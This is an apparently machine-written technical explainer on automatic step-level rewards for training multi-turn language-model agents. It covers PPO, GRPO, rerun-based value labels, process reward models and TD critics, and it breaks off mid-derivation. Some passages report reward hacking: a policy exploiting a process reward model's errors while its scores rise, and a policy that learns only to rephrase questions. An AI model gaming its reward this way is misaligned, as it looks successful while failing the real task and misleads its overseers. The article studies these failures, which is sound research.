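# Automatic step-level rewards for multi-turn language-model agents

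## How multi-turn agents are trained and why one final reward is often too little

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a goal by repeatedly taking an action and reading the result. It may search the web to answer a question, edit files until a program passes its tests, or click through an online shop. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

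For most tasks, the checker can score only the end result. An agent may take forty actions to fix a bug, and its only feedback is whether the tests passed. Working out how much each action contributed to that result is called credit assignment. One approach is to give each action its own score, called a step reward. People can assign step rewards by reading through attempts, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to compute them automatically from final results.

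### Trajectories, values and advantages

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent that answers questions with the help of a search engine. The model writes some reasoning and then a query, and the search engine returns passages of text. This repeats until the model writes an answer. A step, or turn, is one complete model response together with the environment's reply. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full sequence of steps in one attempt, and a prefix is the part of a trajectory up to a given step. At the end, a checker compares the answer with the known correct one and issues the outcome reward $R$. Wang and colleagues use the word overlap between the two answers, a number from 0 to 1, with a negative penalty for malformed output. Other systems give 1 for success and 0 for failure.

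Write $s_t$ for the situation before a step, $a_t$ for the model's response in that step, and $\pi$ for the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule for choosing responses. When the only reward comes at the end, three definitions cover most of what follows:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A = Q - V.$$

The value $V$ is the average outcome reward the agent will get if it continues from this point under its current policy. If rewards are 0 or 1, $V$ is the probability of success. The action value $Q$ is the same average with the next response fixed, and the advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better that response is than the policy's average response at this point. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives the general version, in which rewards can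 arrive at any step and $R$ is the sum of those still to come. Training has to estimate these quantities because a single trajectory contains only one sample of $R$.

### From a reward to an update

Policy-gradient methods move the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient term points toward parameters that make the response $a_t$ more likely. The weight $\Psi_t$ sets the size of the update, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. The sum includes only text that the model wrote, so Wang and colleagues mask out the search results.

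Several choices of weight give the correct gradient on average. The simplest is the trajectory's total reward, used for every step. The advantage also gives the correct gradient on average, and Schulman and colleagues point out that using it brings the variance close to the lowest possible, so a usable gradient estimate needs fewer trajectories. The common algorithms differ mostly in how they approximate the advantage.

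*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which became the workhorse for training language models on human preferences. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a response under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, and so guards against updates that are too large. To estimate the advantage, PPO trains a critic, a separate model that predicts the value from the prefix, and usually combines its predictions by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues:

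$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which is zero until the end if there is only an outcome reward, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The residual $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's prediction over one step plus any reward received. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which has low variance but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. Errors in the critic then no longer bias the gradient, but randomness in every later step adds variance to the estimate.

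A critic for a language model is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that it is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when usually only the last token carries a reward. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), keeps PPO's clipping and drops the critic. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and each attempt's advantage is

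$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, subtracts the average reward of the *other* attempts in the group from each attempt's reward and does not rescale the result. Because that average is independent of the attempt's own reward, the gradient estimate stays unbiased. *REINFORCE++* (2025) also does without a critic but normalizes across the whole training batch. It argues that the mean and standard deviation of, say, 1,024 samples are nearly constant and so add almost no bias.

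### One number for every step

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and the outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, computed by dividing by four, is also 0.5, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. RLOO assigns +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3. Both methods give every step in a trajectory the same advantage. For example, the RLOO objective in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) sums over steps, but its advantage term has no step index. The update would therefore make a pointless search in the first trajectory more likely, and would make an excellent search in the second less likely if the agent then misread the results.

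These mistakes even out over enough data, but training then needs more trajectories. A pointless search turns up in failures as well as successes, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely eventually cancel. Schulman and colleagues observe that the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the length of the task, because the effect of any one action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it.

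How much this matters depends on the task, and there is evidence that it sometimes hardly matters. *Back to Basics* found that plain REINFORCE, which treats a whole response as a single action, beat PPO with its critic by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate across every pairing of dataset and base model, and concluded that modeling partial completions is unnecessary. But those experiments trained models to write single responses, such as summaries, with no outside input between the first token and the last. An agent's trajectory contains many search results and error messages that the model did not write, and each adds randomness to the outcome.

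Group-relative methods such as GRPO and RLOO also get no update from the rewards when all attempts in a group fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the mean. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this happens in a group of $G$ attempts with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a task the agent solves one time in five, that is 41 percent with four attempts and 17 percent with eight.

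Larger groups help, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, but 64 long sessions with a browser or a code repository take much more compute than 64 answers to a math problem. And if an agent solves a task only once in a hundred tries, all 64 attempts will still fail about half the time, leaving the group with zero advantage. Wang and colleagues call this advantage collapse. When they trained search agents with GRPO on two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, a substantial share of groups had zero advantage, and the smaller model had more of them.

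Normalizing over the whole batch, as *REINFORCE++* does in its basic form, avoids an advantage of exactly zero. If all four attempts at a task fail while other tasks in the batch go better, all four receive a negative advantage. But every step of those attempts receives the same negative number, so the update discourages the good searches along with the bad ones.

### A search agent, step by step

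In this invented example of a finer signal, a search agent has to find out which country a film's director comes from. Its chance of ending with the right answer starts at 0.2. The first search finds the director's name, which raises the chance to 0.5. The second returns pages about someone else with the same name, and the chance stays at 0.5. The third finds a biography, which raises the chance to 0.9. The agent then answers correctly and receives an outcome reward of 1.

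| Step | Value before | Value after | Change in value | Outcome minus value before | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Second search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Third search | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Answer | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1 |

The GRPO column assumes that this was one of the two successes in the group of four above. With a perfect critic and no discount, GAE gives the change in value at $\lambda = 0$ and the outcome minus the value before the step at $\lambda = 1$. The second search achieved nothing, but it gets +0.5 at $\lambda = 1$. Its average at that setting is still zero, because half of all continuations from the same point succeed and yield +0.5, and half fail and yield −0.5. However, the agent would have to continue from there many times for the average to get close to zero, whereas the change in value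 is zero after a single run.

The changes are also useful when an attempt fails. If the agent had misread the biography and answered wrongly, they would have been +0.3, 0, +0.4 and −0.9. Even in a group where every attempt fails, changes like these still distinguish the useful searches from the wrong answer.

Even when the values are exact, the change in value in any single trajectory reflects both the agent's choice and luck in what the environment returns. The first search may have been a mediocre query that happened to hit a good page. Schulman and colleagues show that the change in value equals the advantage when averaged over everything the search engine might have returned.

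The four changes add up to 0.8, which is the outcome of 1 minus the starting value of 0.2. This always happens. If the value after the last of $T$ steps is set equal to the outcome, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = R - V(s_0),$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Step rewards of this kind spread the outcome over the steps without inflating it.

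The identity also holds for wrong values, so a method can satisfy it perfectly and still credit the wrong steps. If we replace 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, the changes become +0.7, −0.8, +0.2 and +0.7. They still sum to 0.8, but the pointless second search now looks very harmful and the decisive third one looks minor.

### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Adding rewards to a task can change what the agent learns to do. If the agent gets a small bonus for each new document it opens, the best policy may be to keep opening documents forever and never answer. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that early experimenters had this problem when an area of the task gave a positive reward and leaving it carried no penalty, because agents could collect more reward by returning repeatedly.

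Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add to every step the reward

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is potential-based shaping, and by the theorem it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other transformation of the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a previously suboptimal policy optimal. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) likewise state in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential-based shaping preserves the set of optimal policies for any reward function, however the environment responds to actions.

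The summing identity explains why it works. Without a discount, the added rewards over a whole trajectory sum to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ shifts the total of every attempt at the task by the same amount. But it can influence where it ends up, and Grześ shows that shaping can therefore favor a worse end state in tasks that stop. In the paper's example, one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the zero-reward state the better choice for any discount factor above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory ends fixes this.

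The changes in value for the search agent fit this form exactly if the potential is the value at each step (0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9), followed by zero at the end. The final step receives the outcome reward of 1 plus a shaping term of −0.9, which makes +0.1, as in the table. Suppose instead that the potential is a model's confidence in the answer, which rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but the answer is wrong. If the potential stays at 0.9 at the end, the total reward for the failed attempt is 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7. If it is set to zero at the end, the last step receives −0.9 and the total is −0.2.

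The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. Schulman and colleagues show that shaping leaves the advantages unchanged, since it subtracts the same potential from $Q$ and $V$. Step rewards of this form would therefore have no effect if the advantages were exact, so any benefit must come from better estimates from a limited number of trajectories. The guarantee also assumes that the rewards are used as given. Normalizing them within a group first can break the cancellation it depends on.

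### Human labels, and what agents add

Step rewards for language models began with people checking mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 model-written solutions to grade-school problems, which yielded 9,856 step labels. Training on final-answer feedback alone gave about the same error rate as imitating human-written solutions, 23.5 percent compared with 22.3 percent. But a model trained on final answers without human-written solutions reasoned wrongly in 12.4 percent of the problems it got right. Using a reward model trained only on outcomes lowered that figure to 5.5 percent, and the best method with step-level feedback reached 3.8 percent. The outcome-trained reward model's judgments agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcomes it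 had learned from, an early hint that final results alone can yield information about steps.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then collected 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems and used them to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. When they used these scores to choose among many sampled solutions, they solved 78.2 percent of a set of test problems, well above the result with a reward model trained on outcomes. They did not use the scores for reinforcement learning. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe human annotation as accurate but costly and limited in scale. Much later work has replaced it with automatic labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels now come mostly from annotators or from the results of sampled continuations.

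All of this is harder with agents. A model can continue a math solution from any line because the solution is just text. An agent's situation also includes things its transcript omits, such as database contents or the state of a login session, so feeding the same text back to the model may not recreate that situation. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Trajectories are also long, commonly 10 to 100 turns or more, with 5 to 20 in a simulated web shop and 20 to over 100 in software repair, as estimated in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). Individual steps are also harder to judge. An annotator can tell whether a line of algebra is correct, but a search query may be the most sensible thing to try, given what the agent knows, and still return nothing useful.

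## Estimating a step's value by rerunning the task from that point

The most direct way to estimate the value of an agent's position after a step is to have the agent finish the task from there many times and count the successes. This method works without a critic or human labels, but it requires a way to return to the same position and far more model calls than the original attempt.

### The procedure

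To score a trajectory, the training system restores the environment to how it stood after a given step and lets the policy finish the task from there $K$ times. The average outcome is an estimate of the value at that point:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th rerun. The system does the same at every step and rewards each step with the difference $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. For the last step, the actual outcome takes the place of the later estimate. Averaging over random samples in this way is Monte Carlo estimation, and papers often call the results Monte Carlo labels.

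Suppose the agent looking for the film director's country is rerun 16 times from each point and succeeds 3 times from the start, 8 times after the first search, 9 after the second and 14 after the third. The estimated values are then 0.19, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.88, and the four steps receive rewards of about +0.31, +0.06, +0.31 and +0.13. These are close to the true changes of +0.3, 0, +0.4 and +0.1, but estimating them took 64 reruns for a four-step attempt.

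The computation required grows roughly with the square of the task's length, because a longer task has more points to rerun from and each rerun takes longer. For a 20-step attempt, 16 reruns from the start of every step add up to 3,360 steps if each rerun ends at step 20, which is 168 times as many as in the attempt itself.

### Origins in mathematics

Researchers first tried this on math problems, where the text so far is nearly the whole state. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution eight times. They considered a soft label, which is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They trained a PRM on about 440,000 solutions with hard labels, then used its scores as rewards at the end of each reasoning step in PPO. This raised Mistral-7B's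 accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on the harder MATH set. PPO with a reward model trained only on outcomes reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent, about two points lower on each.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) left out the reward model and did the reruns during training. They kept the rest of PPO but replaced the critic's predictions with averages over nine reruns. The policy did not learn from the reruns directly. With both models they tried, this method beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on GSM8K and MATH. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion one. Even so, the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the total time PPO needed, and the smaller one in about a third.

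Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each of many points and treated each point's average result as its true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The share of correct estimates from PPO's critic rose to 65 percent during training, while the share from nine reruns stayed between 70 and 90 percent. When the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training.

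Estimates from nine reruns look surprisingly accurate here. If the true success rate is exactly one half, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by more than 0.05. The high accuracy therefore suggests that most of these partial solutions were almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, which makes their success rates easy to estimate.

### How many reruns it takes

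If the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of an average over $K$ reruns is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. For $p = 0.5$ and 16 reruns, this is 0.125. A step reward is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, or 0.177. Many useful steps change the chance of success by less than that. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes 200 reruns at each point.

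In the film example, the second search leaves the chance of success at 0.5. With 16 reruns before it and 16 after, its reward will still differ from zero by at least 0.19 about 38 percent of the time. If the estimate after the second search is too high, that search gets too much credit and the next one too little by the same amount.

Hard labels have a different problem. They often give a 1 to points that are unlikely to lead to success, and more reruns make this worse. A point with success rate $p$ gets the label 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^K$ after $K$ reruns. For a point with a 10 percent chance of success, this is 34 percent with four reruns and 81 percent with 16. With 16 reruns, the film agent's starting point, which has a 20 percent chance, would get the label 1 about 97 percent of the time. Every later point would get it even more often, so the differences between steps would almost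 always be zero.

Wang, Li and colleagues found signs of this when they checked 160 steps by hand. With four completions, hard labels agreed with the human judgment 86 percent of the time, but agreement fell as they added more completions. They attributed the drop to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgments with more completions.

However, soft labels do not always train a better PRM. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment with eight completions per step and 3 million training examples. Soft and hard labels performed about equally well before the researchers filtered the data, but hard labels did much better afterward. Labels from a model judge or human annotators worked better than either kind of rerun label.

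The figure of 200 reruns applies when the difference itself is the reward. A PRM can be trained with fewer reruns per point, because it learns from many noisy labels at once and can average over similar situations. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to divide a fixed sampling budget when training such a model for math. Covering more solutions with few reruns each worked better when the budget was small, while more reruns per point worked better when it was large.

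### Rerun labels for agents

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoided restoring an agent's environment in the middle of a task. The framework, called AgentPRM, starts the policy on the same task many times from the beginning. It then looks for trajectories that passed through the same situation $s$ and took the same action $a$ there, and averages their returns:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal G(s,a)}\;\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k.$$

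Here $\mathcal G(s,a)$ is the set of those trajectories, and $t$ is the step at which each trajectory took action $a$. A PRM learns to predict these averages, and the policy then trains on the PRM's scores. The new policy collects the trajectories for the next round. A penalty keeps each policy close to the previous one, because the PRM was trained only on the previous policy's behavior.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model started at 64.9 percent success on unfamiliar games and reached 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 percent over three rounds. It reached 91.0 percent when it sampled 16 responses at every turn and the PRM chose among them.

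A situation here is the whole history of observations and actions, so two trajectories share a situation only if they were identical up to that point. Choudhury found that few situations came up more than once. Many labels are therefore the return of a single trajectory, and the averaging has to come from the PRM generalizing across similar histories.

The policy can also learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. With a PRM trained on 10,000 trajectories, the policy's success rate fell from 82 to 70 percent after 400 training steps, while the PRM's scores kept rising. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when this happened, but they all rose together.

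A variant called InversePRM is for tasks with no outcome reward but with demonstrations from an expert. It relies on the fact that the reward for one step equals $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ on average, where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the policy's next action. The PRM learns to make this difference large for the expert's steps and small for the agent's own:

$$\sigma\big(Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma Q_\phi(s',a')\big) \to \begin{cases}1 & \text{expert's step}\\ 0 & \text{agent's step,}\end{cases}$$

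where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With 10,000 demonstrations from an agent that succeeded 91.0 percent of the time, InversePRM reached 82.8 percent after one round and 86.6 after two. Simply imitating the same demonstrations gave 63.4 percent. AgentPRM was at 85.8 percent after two rounds, so the demonstrations mostly sped up the first round. It is hard to say how much data they saved, because Choudhury gives the number of trajectories behind AgentPRM's results as 10,000 per round in one place and 70,000 in another.

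Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, did rerun from the middle of trajectories, for agents that search and browse the web. They had the model Qwen3-32B finish the task $M = 8$ times from before and after a step. With $m_t$ as the success rate after step $t$, the step's score is

$$g_t = (m_t - m_{t-1}) \times M/2.$$

A step that raises the success rate from four in eight to six in eight thus scores +1. Lee and colleagues call this score information gain, although it measures a change in success rate. They built 2,294 pairs of alternative steps and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM to predict the scores and to rank each pair. They gave less weight to pairs with similar scores, since their order may be due to noise.

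They used the PRM to choose among four candidate steps at each turn, and left reinforcement learning to future work. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 38.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 62.9 to 66.8 percent for Tongyi DeepResearch, a specialized search agent. Much of the gain came from a separate design choice, which was to give the PRM a running summary of the trajectory instead of the full history. On a subset of the tests, Qwen3-32B averaged 36.0 percent alone, 39.5 percent with a PRM that read the full history, and 47.2 percent with one that read the summary.

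Lee and colleagues also measured the noise in their labels, using 32 reruns per step as the reference. Noise changed which step in a pair looked better 3.6 percent of the time with four reruns and 1.8 percent with 16. The true error rates are probably somewhat higher, since the smaller samples came from the same 32 reruns. The rates were low partly because the steps in most pairs differed widely in value. Telling a good step from a bad one takes fewer reruns than measuring how much a typical step contributed.

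### Choosing who does the reruns

The value of a position depends on who continues from it. A strong model may recover from a mistake that a weaker one cannot. Setlur and colleagues recommend doing the reruns with a different policy from the one in training, which they call a prover. Training then weights each step by

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets how much the prover counts.

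If the prover is the policy itself, the second term only makes the update larger, because $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ change the policy in the same direction on average. This argument assumes exact values, so it does not conflict with *VinePPO*, which benefited from estimating the policy's own advantages more accurately than a critic could.

A prover that always succeeds or always fails, whatever step it starts from, is no help because no step changes its success rate. Setlur and colleagues proved that the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's advantages vary more among the actions the policy might take, and smaller when those advantages conflict with the policy's own.

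A simple prover lets the policy try $n$ times and counts a success if any try is right. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for hard labels. With four tries, a step that raises the policy's chance from 5 to 10 percent raises the prover's from 19 to 34 percent, which is easier to detect. With 32 tries, a step that raises the policy's chance from 20 to 50 percent raises the prover's by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In tests with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four tries worked better than two or 32.

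In reinforcement learning on MATH problems, rewards from a prover raised test accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, using about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for itself and for the 9-billion-parameter model. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding steps with a strong prover's success rate rather than the change in that rate. The policy learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

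Choudhury tried a similar idea on ALFWorld, with labels that gave equal weight to the policy's own $\hat Q$ and the advantage under a reference policy with a 65 percent success rate. With 10,000 trajectories and no reference policy, success fell to 32 percent during training before recovering. With the reference policy, it climbed steadily to 82 percent. However, the reference policy's values came from a separate 70,000 trajectories, so the better run also used much more data.

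Other agent researchers have picked a convenient policy to do the reruns. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) uses a fixed copy of the agent, saved at the end of supervised training. In *ProAct*'s (2026) experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model took 3 to 6 seconds per step. At that speed, the 3,360 steps needed to score one 20-step attempt would take about three to six hours if run one after another. *ProAct* therefore uses a random policy for the reruns. Its reruns are fast, but nearly every step would score zero in a task that random actions almost never complete.

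### Returning to the same situation

Even in mathematics, giving the model the same text again does not restore its exact state. Rounding errors depend on how the computer groups its calculations, so the probabilities change slightly. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on GSM8K problems at tokens where the model was nearly undecided. For 34 to 49 percent of the included estimates, re-feeding the text gave a different sign from resuming the model's stored internal state, counting changes to or from zero. Repeating the run from the stored state already changed the sign for 9 to 23 percent. The extra errors from re-feeding averaged about zero, and software that fixes the order of the calculations removed them. They matter mainly for methods that keep only steps above some threshold.

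With agents, the errors can all go in one direction. Suppose an agent installs a software package in its third step, and the reruns start from the same transcript in a fresh environment. The transcript shows the package as installed, but the fresh environment doesn't have it, so the reruns fail and a useful step looks worthless. More reruns do not correct this error. Zhang proves that when the transcript omits part of the state, histories, actions and outcomes may not determine whether an action helped or hurt. Comparing two actions from the same restored state avoids this problem, provided everything afterward follows the same rules.

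*Belayer* (2026) defines a faithful copy as one that includes the transcript, the files and the running programs. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each coding attempt in a small virtual machine and saves the changes to its disk after every turn. It avoids saving the machine's memory by forbidding background processes, which rules out tasks that need a server to keep running between turns. For agents that use a browser, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves the browser's memory.

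Copying a task's state at a given step no longer takes much time. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return to an earlier state in milliseconds and start many copies from it. In the search experiments of *Planarian* (2026), full snapshots took ten times as long as saving only the changes, but most of that time overlapped with the wait for the language model. The reruns themselves still take the most time.

A snapshot of the machine does not capture the state of external services. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* does not guarantee that a restored browser will behave identically when it relies on them. A live website may change its prices between reruns or start blocking the agent after too many visits. Paid services charge for every rerun, and an agent that sends an email in the original attempt may send it again in each of 16 continuations. Developers can replace these services with simulated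 ones, but the reruns then measure how well a step works in the simulation.

Search trees reduce the computation needed by counting each continuation toward every point it passes through. A critic trained by temporal-difference learning needs no reruns. *AgentPRM* (2025) directly compares this approach with labels from reruns. It is separate from Choudhury's work, despite the shared name.

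## Learning a value function from complete trajectories

A critic can learn to predict the value of a position from attempts that each run once from start to finish, so the environment never has to return to an earlier state. The trained critic can then score each step of a new attempt by how much the step changes the predicted value. But the scores are only as good as the predictions, and an error in one prediction can spread to others.

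### The temporal-difference update

The simplest training label for a position is the final outcome. Every position in a successful attempt gets a 1 and every position in a failed attempt gets a 0. A critic that fits many such labels learns the average outcome for similar positions. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the critic's own prediction one step later:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big].$$

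The expression in brackets is the residual $\delta_t$ from GAE, and $\eta$ sets how much of the gap each update closes. After the last step there is no later prediction, so the label is the outcome. GAE also supplies labels between the TD label and the final outcome, by adding the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ to the current prediction. The result is the TD label at $\lambda = 0$ and the final outcome at $\lambda = 1$ without a discount.

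Suppose an untrained critic predicts 0.5 everywhere, and the agent looking for the film director's country completes its successful four-step attempt. Without a discount, the labels are:

| Position | Prediction | Label at $\lambda = 0$ | Label at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Label at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1 |
| After first search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
| After second search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
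| After third search | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, one pass over this attempt changes only the last prediction, from 0.5 to 0.55. A second pass also raises the second-to-last prediction, to 0.505. Each pass carries the outcome back only one step, which is slow for a 50-step task. With $\lambda = 0.95$, all four predictions rise on the first pass. Failed attempts lower them again, and over many attempts they should settle near the true values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9.

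TD labels are useful because they vary less than outcomes. Suppose the first search finds the director's name 40 percent of the time, and the agent then has a 0.5 chance of success. If the search fails, the agent has no chance, so the starting value is 0.2. An outcome label is 0 or 1 and has a variance of 0.16. An accurate prediction made after the first search is 0 or 0.5 and has a variance of 0.06, because luck in the later steps doesn't affect it. With the predicted label, the critic needs only about three eighths as many attempts to estimate the starting value equally well.

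But this relies on the later prediction being right. If the critic predicts 0.8 instead of 0.5 once the agent has the name, the starting value moves toward 0.32. More attempts will not fix this until the critic corrects the later prediction. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this bias but brings back some of the variance.

### A critic for whole turns

An early system to use such a critic for multi-turn agents came from Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*. It treats a complete response as one action for the critic, while the policy still learns token by token. One model estimates $Q$ and another estimates $V$, with these labels:

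$$Q(s,a) \to r + \gamma \bar V(s'), \qquad V(s) \to \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. The bars mark copies of the two models that change slowly, so that the labels do not jump with every update. The advantage $Q - V$ then serves as the reward for every token in the response.

A token-level critic has to carry the outcome back through every token the agent wrote. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an existing token-level method took more than ten days to converge, while imitating the best attempts took less than a day. They also derived worst-case bounds on the error of the estimated advantages. The bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ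 by less.

The design can also reuse old trajectories, which PPO discards after an update because they came from an earlier policy. *ArCHer* computes the labels for $V$ from new responses by the current policy, so the critic can keep learning from old data. The model for $Q$ scores these responses, so no new interaction with the environment is needed.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to find one of 157 words and loses a point for each turn without a correct guess. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while *ArCHer* needed fewer than 1,000. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the turn-level critic, because PPO worked token by token and also discarded its old data. In a similar game about cities, *ArCHer* became unstable when it kept only the latest 48 attempts. Most of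 the experiments used GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters, so they provide little evidence of how well such critics work for current agents.

### Promise and progress

Two papers are called *AgentPRM*. Choudhury's *AgentPRM* learns from averaged returns. The other, which Xi, Liao and colleagues published in November 2025, trains its scoring model by TD learning.

The scoring model of Xi and colleagues reads the history and the agent's latest response and predicts the action value. Let $M_t$ be its score for step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ the training label. The loss is

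$$\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2.$$

The first term trains the model to predict how likely the agent is to succeed after this step, which Xi and colleagues call promise. The second trains it to predict the change since the previous step, which they call progress. They set $\beta$ to 1. The labels come from GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$:

$$\hat Q_t = M_{t-1} + \hat A_t, \qquad \hat Q_T = R.$$

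To train the model, they collect 16 complete attempts per task, compute labels from the model's current scores, update the model, and repeat with the new scores.

The progress term relies on an assumption about the environment. The advantage of a step is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$. If the environment always responds to the same action in the same way, the previous action fully determines the current situation. With no reward in between and no discount, $V(s_t)$ then equals $Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, and the advantage becomes

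$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

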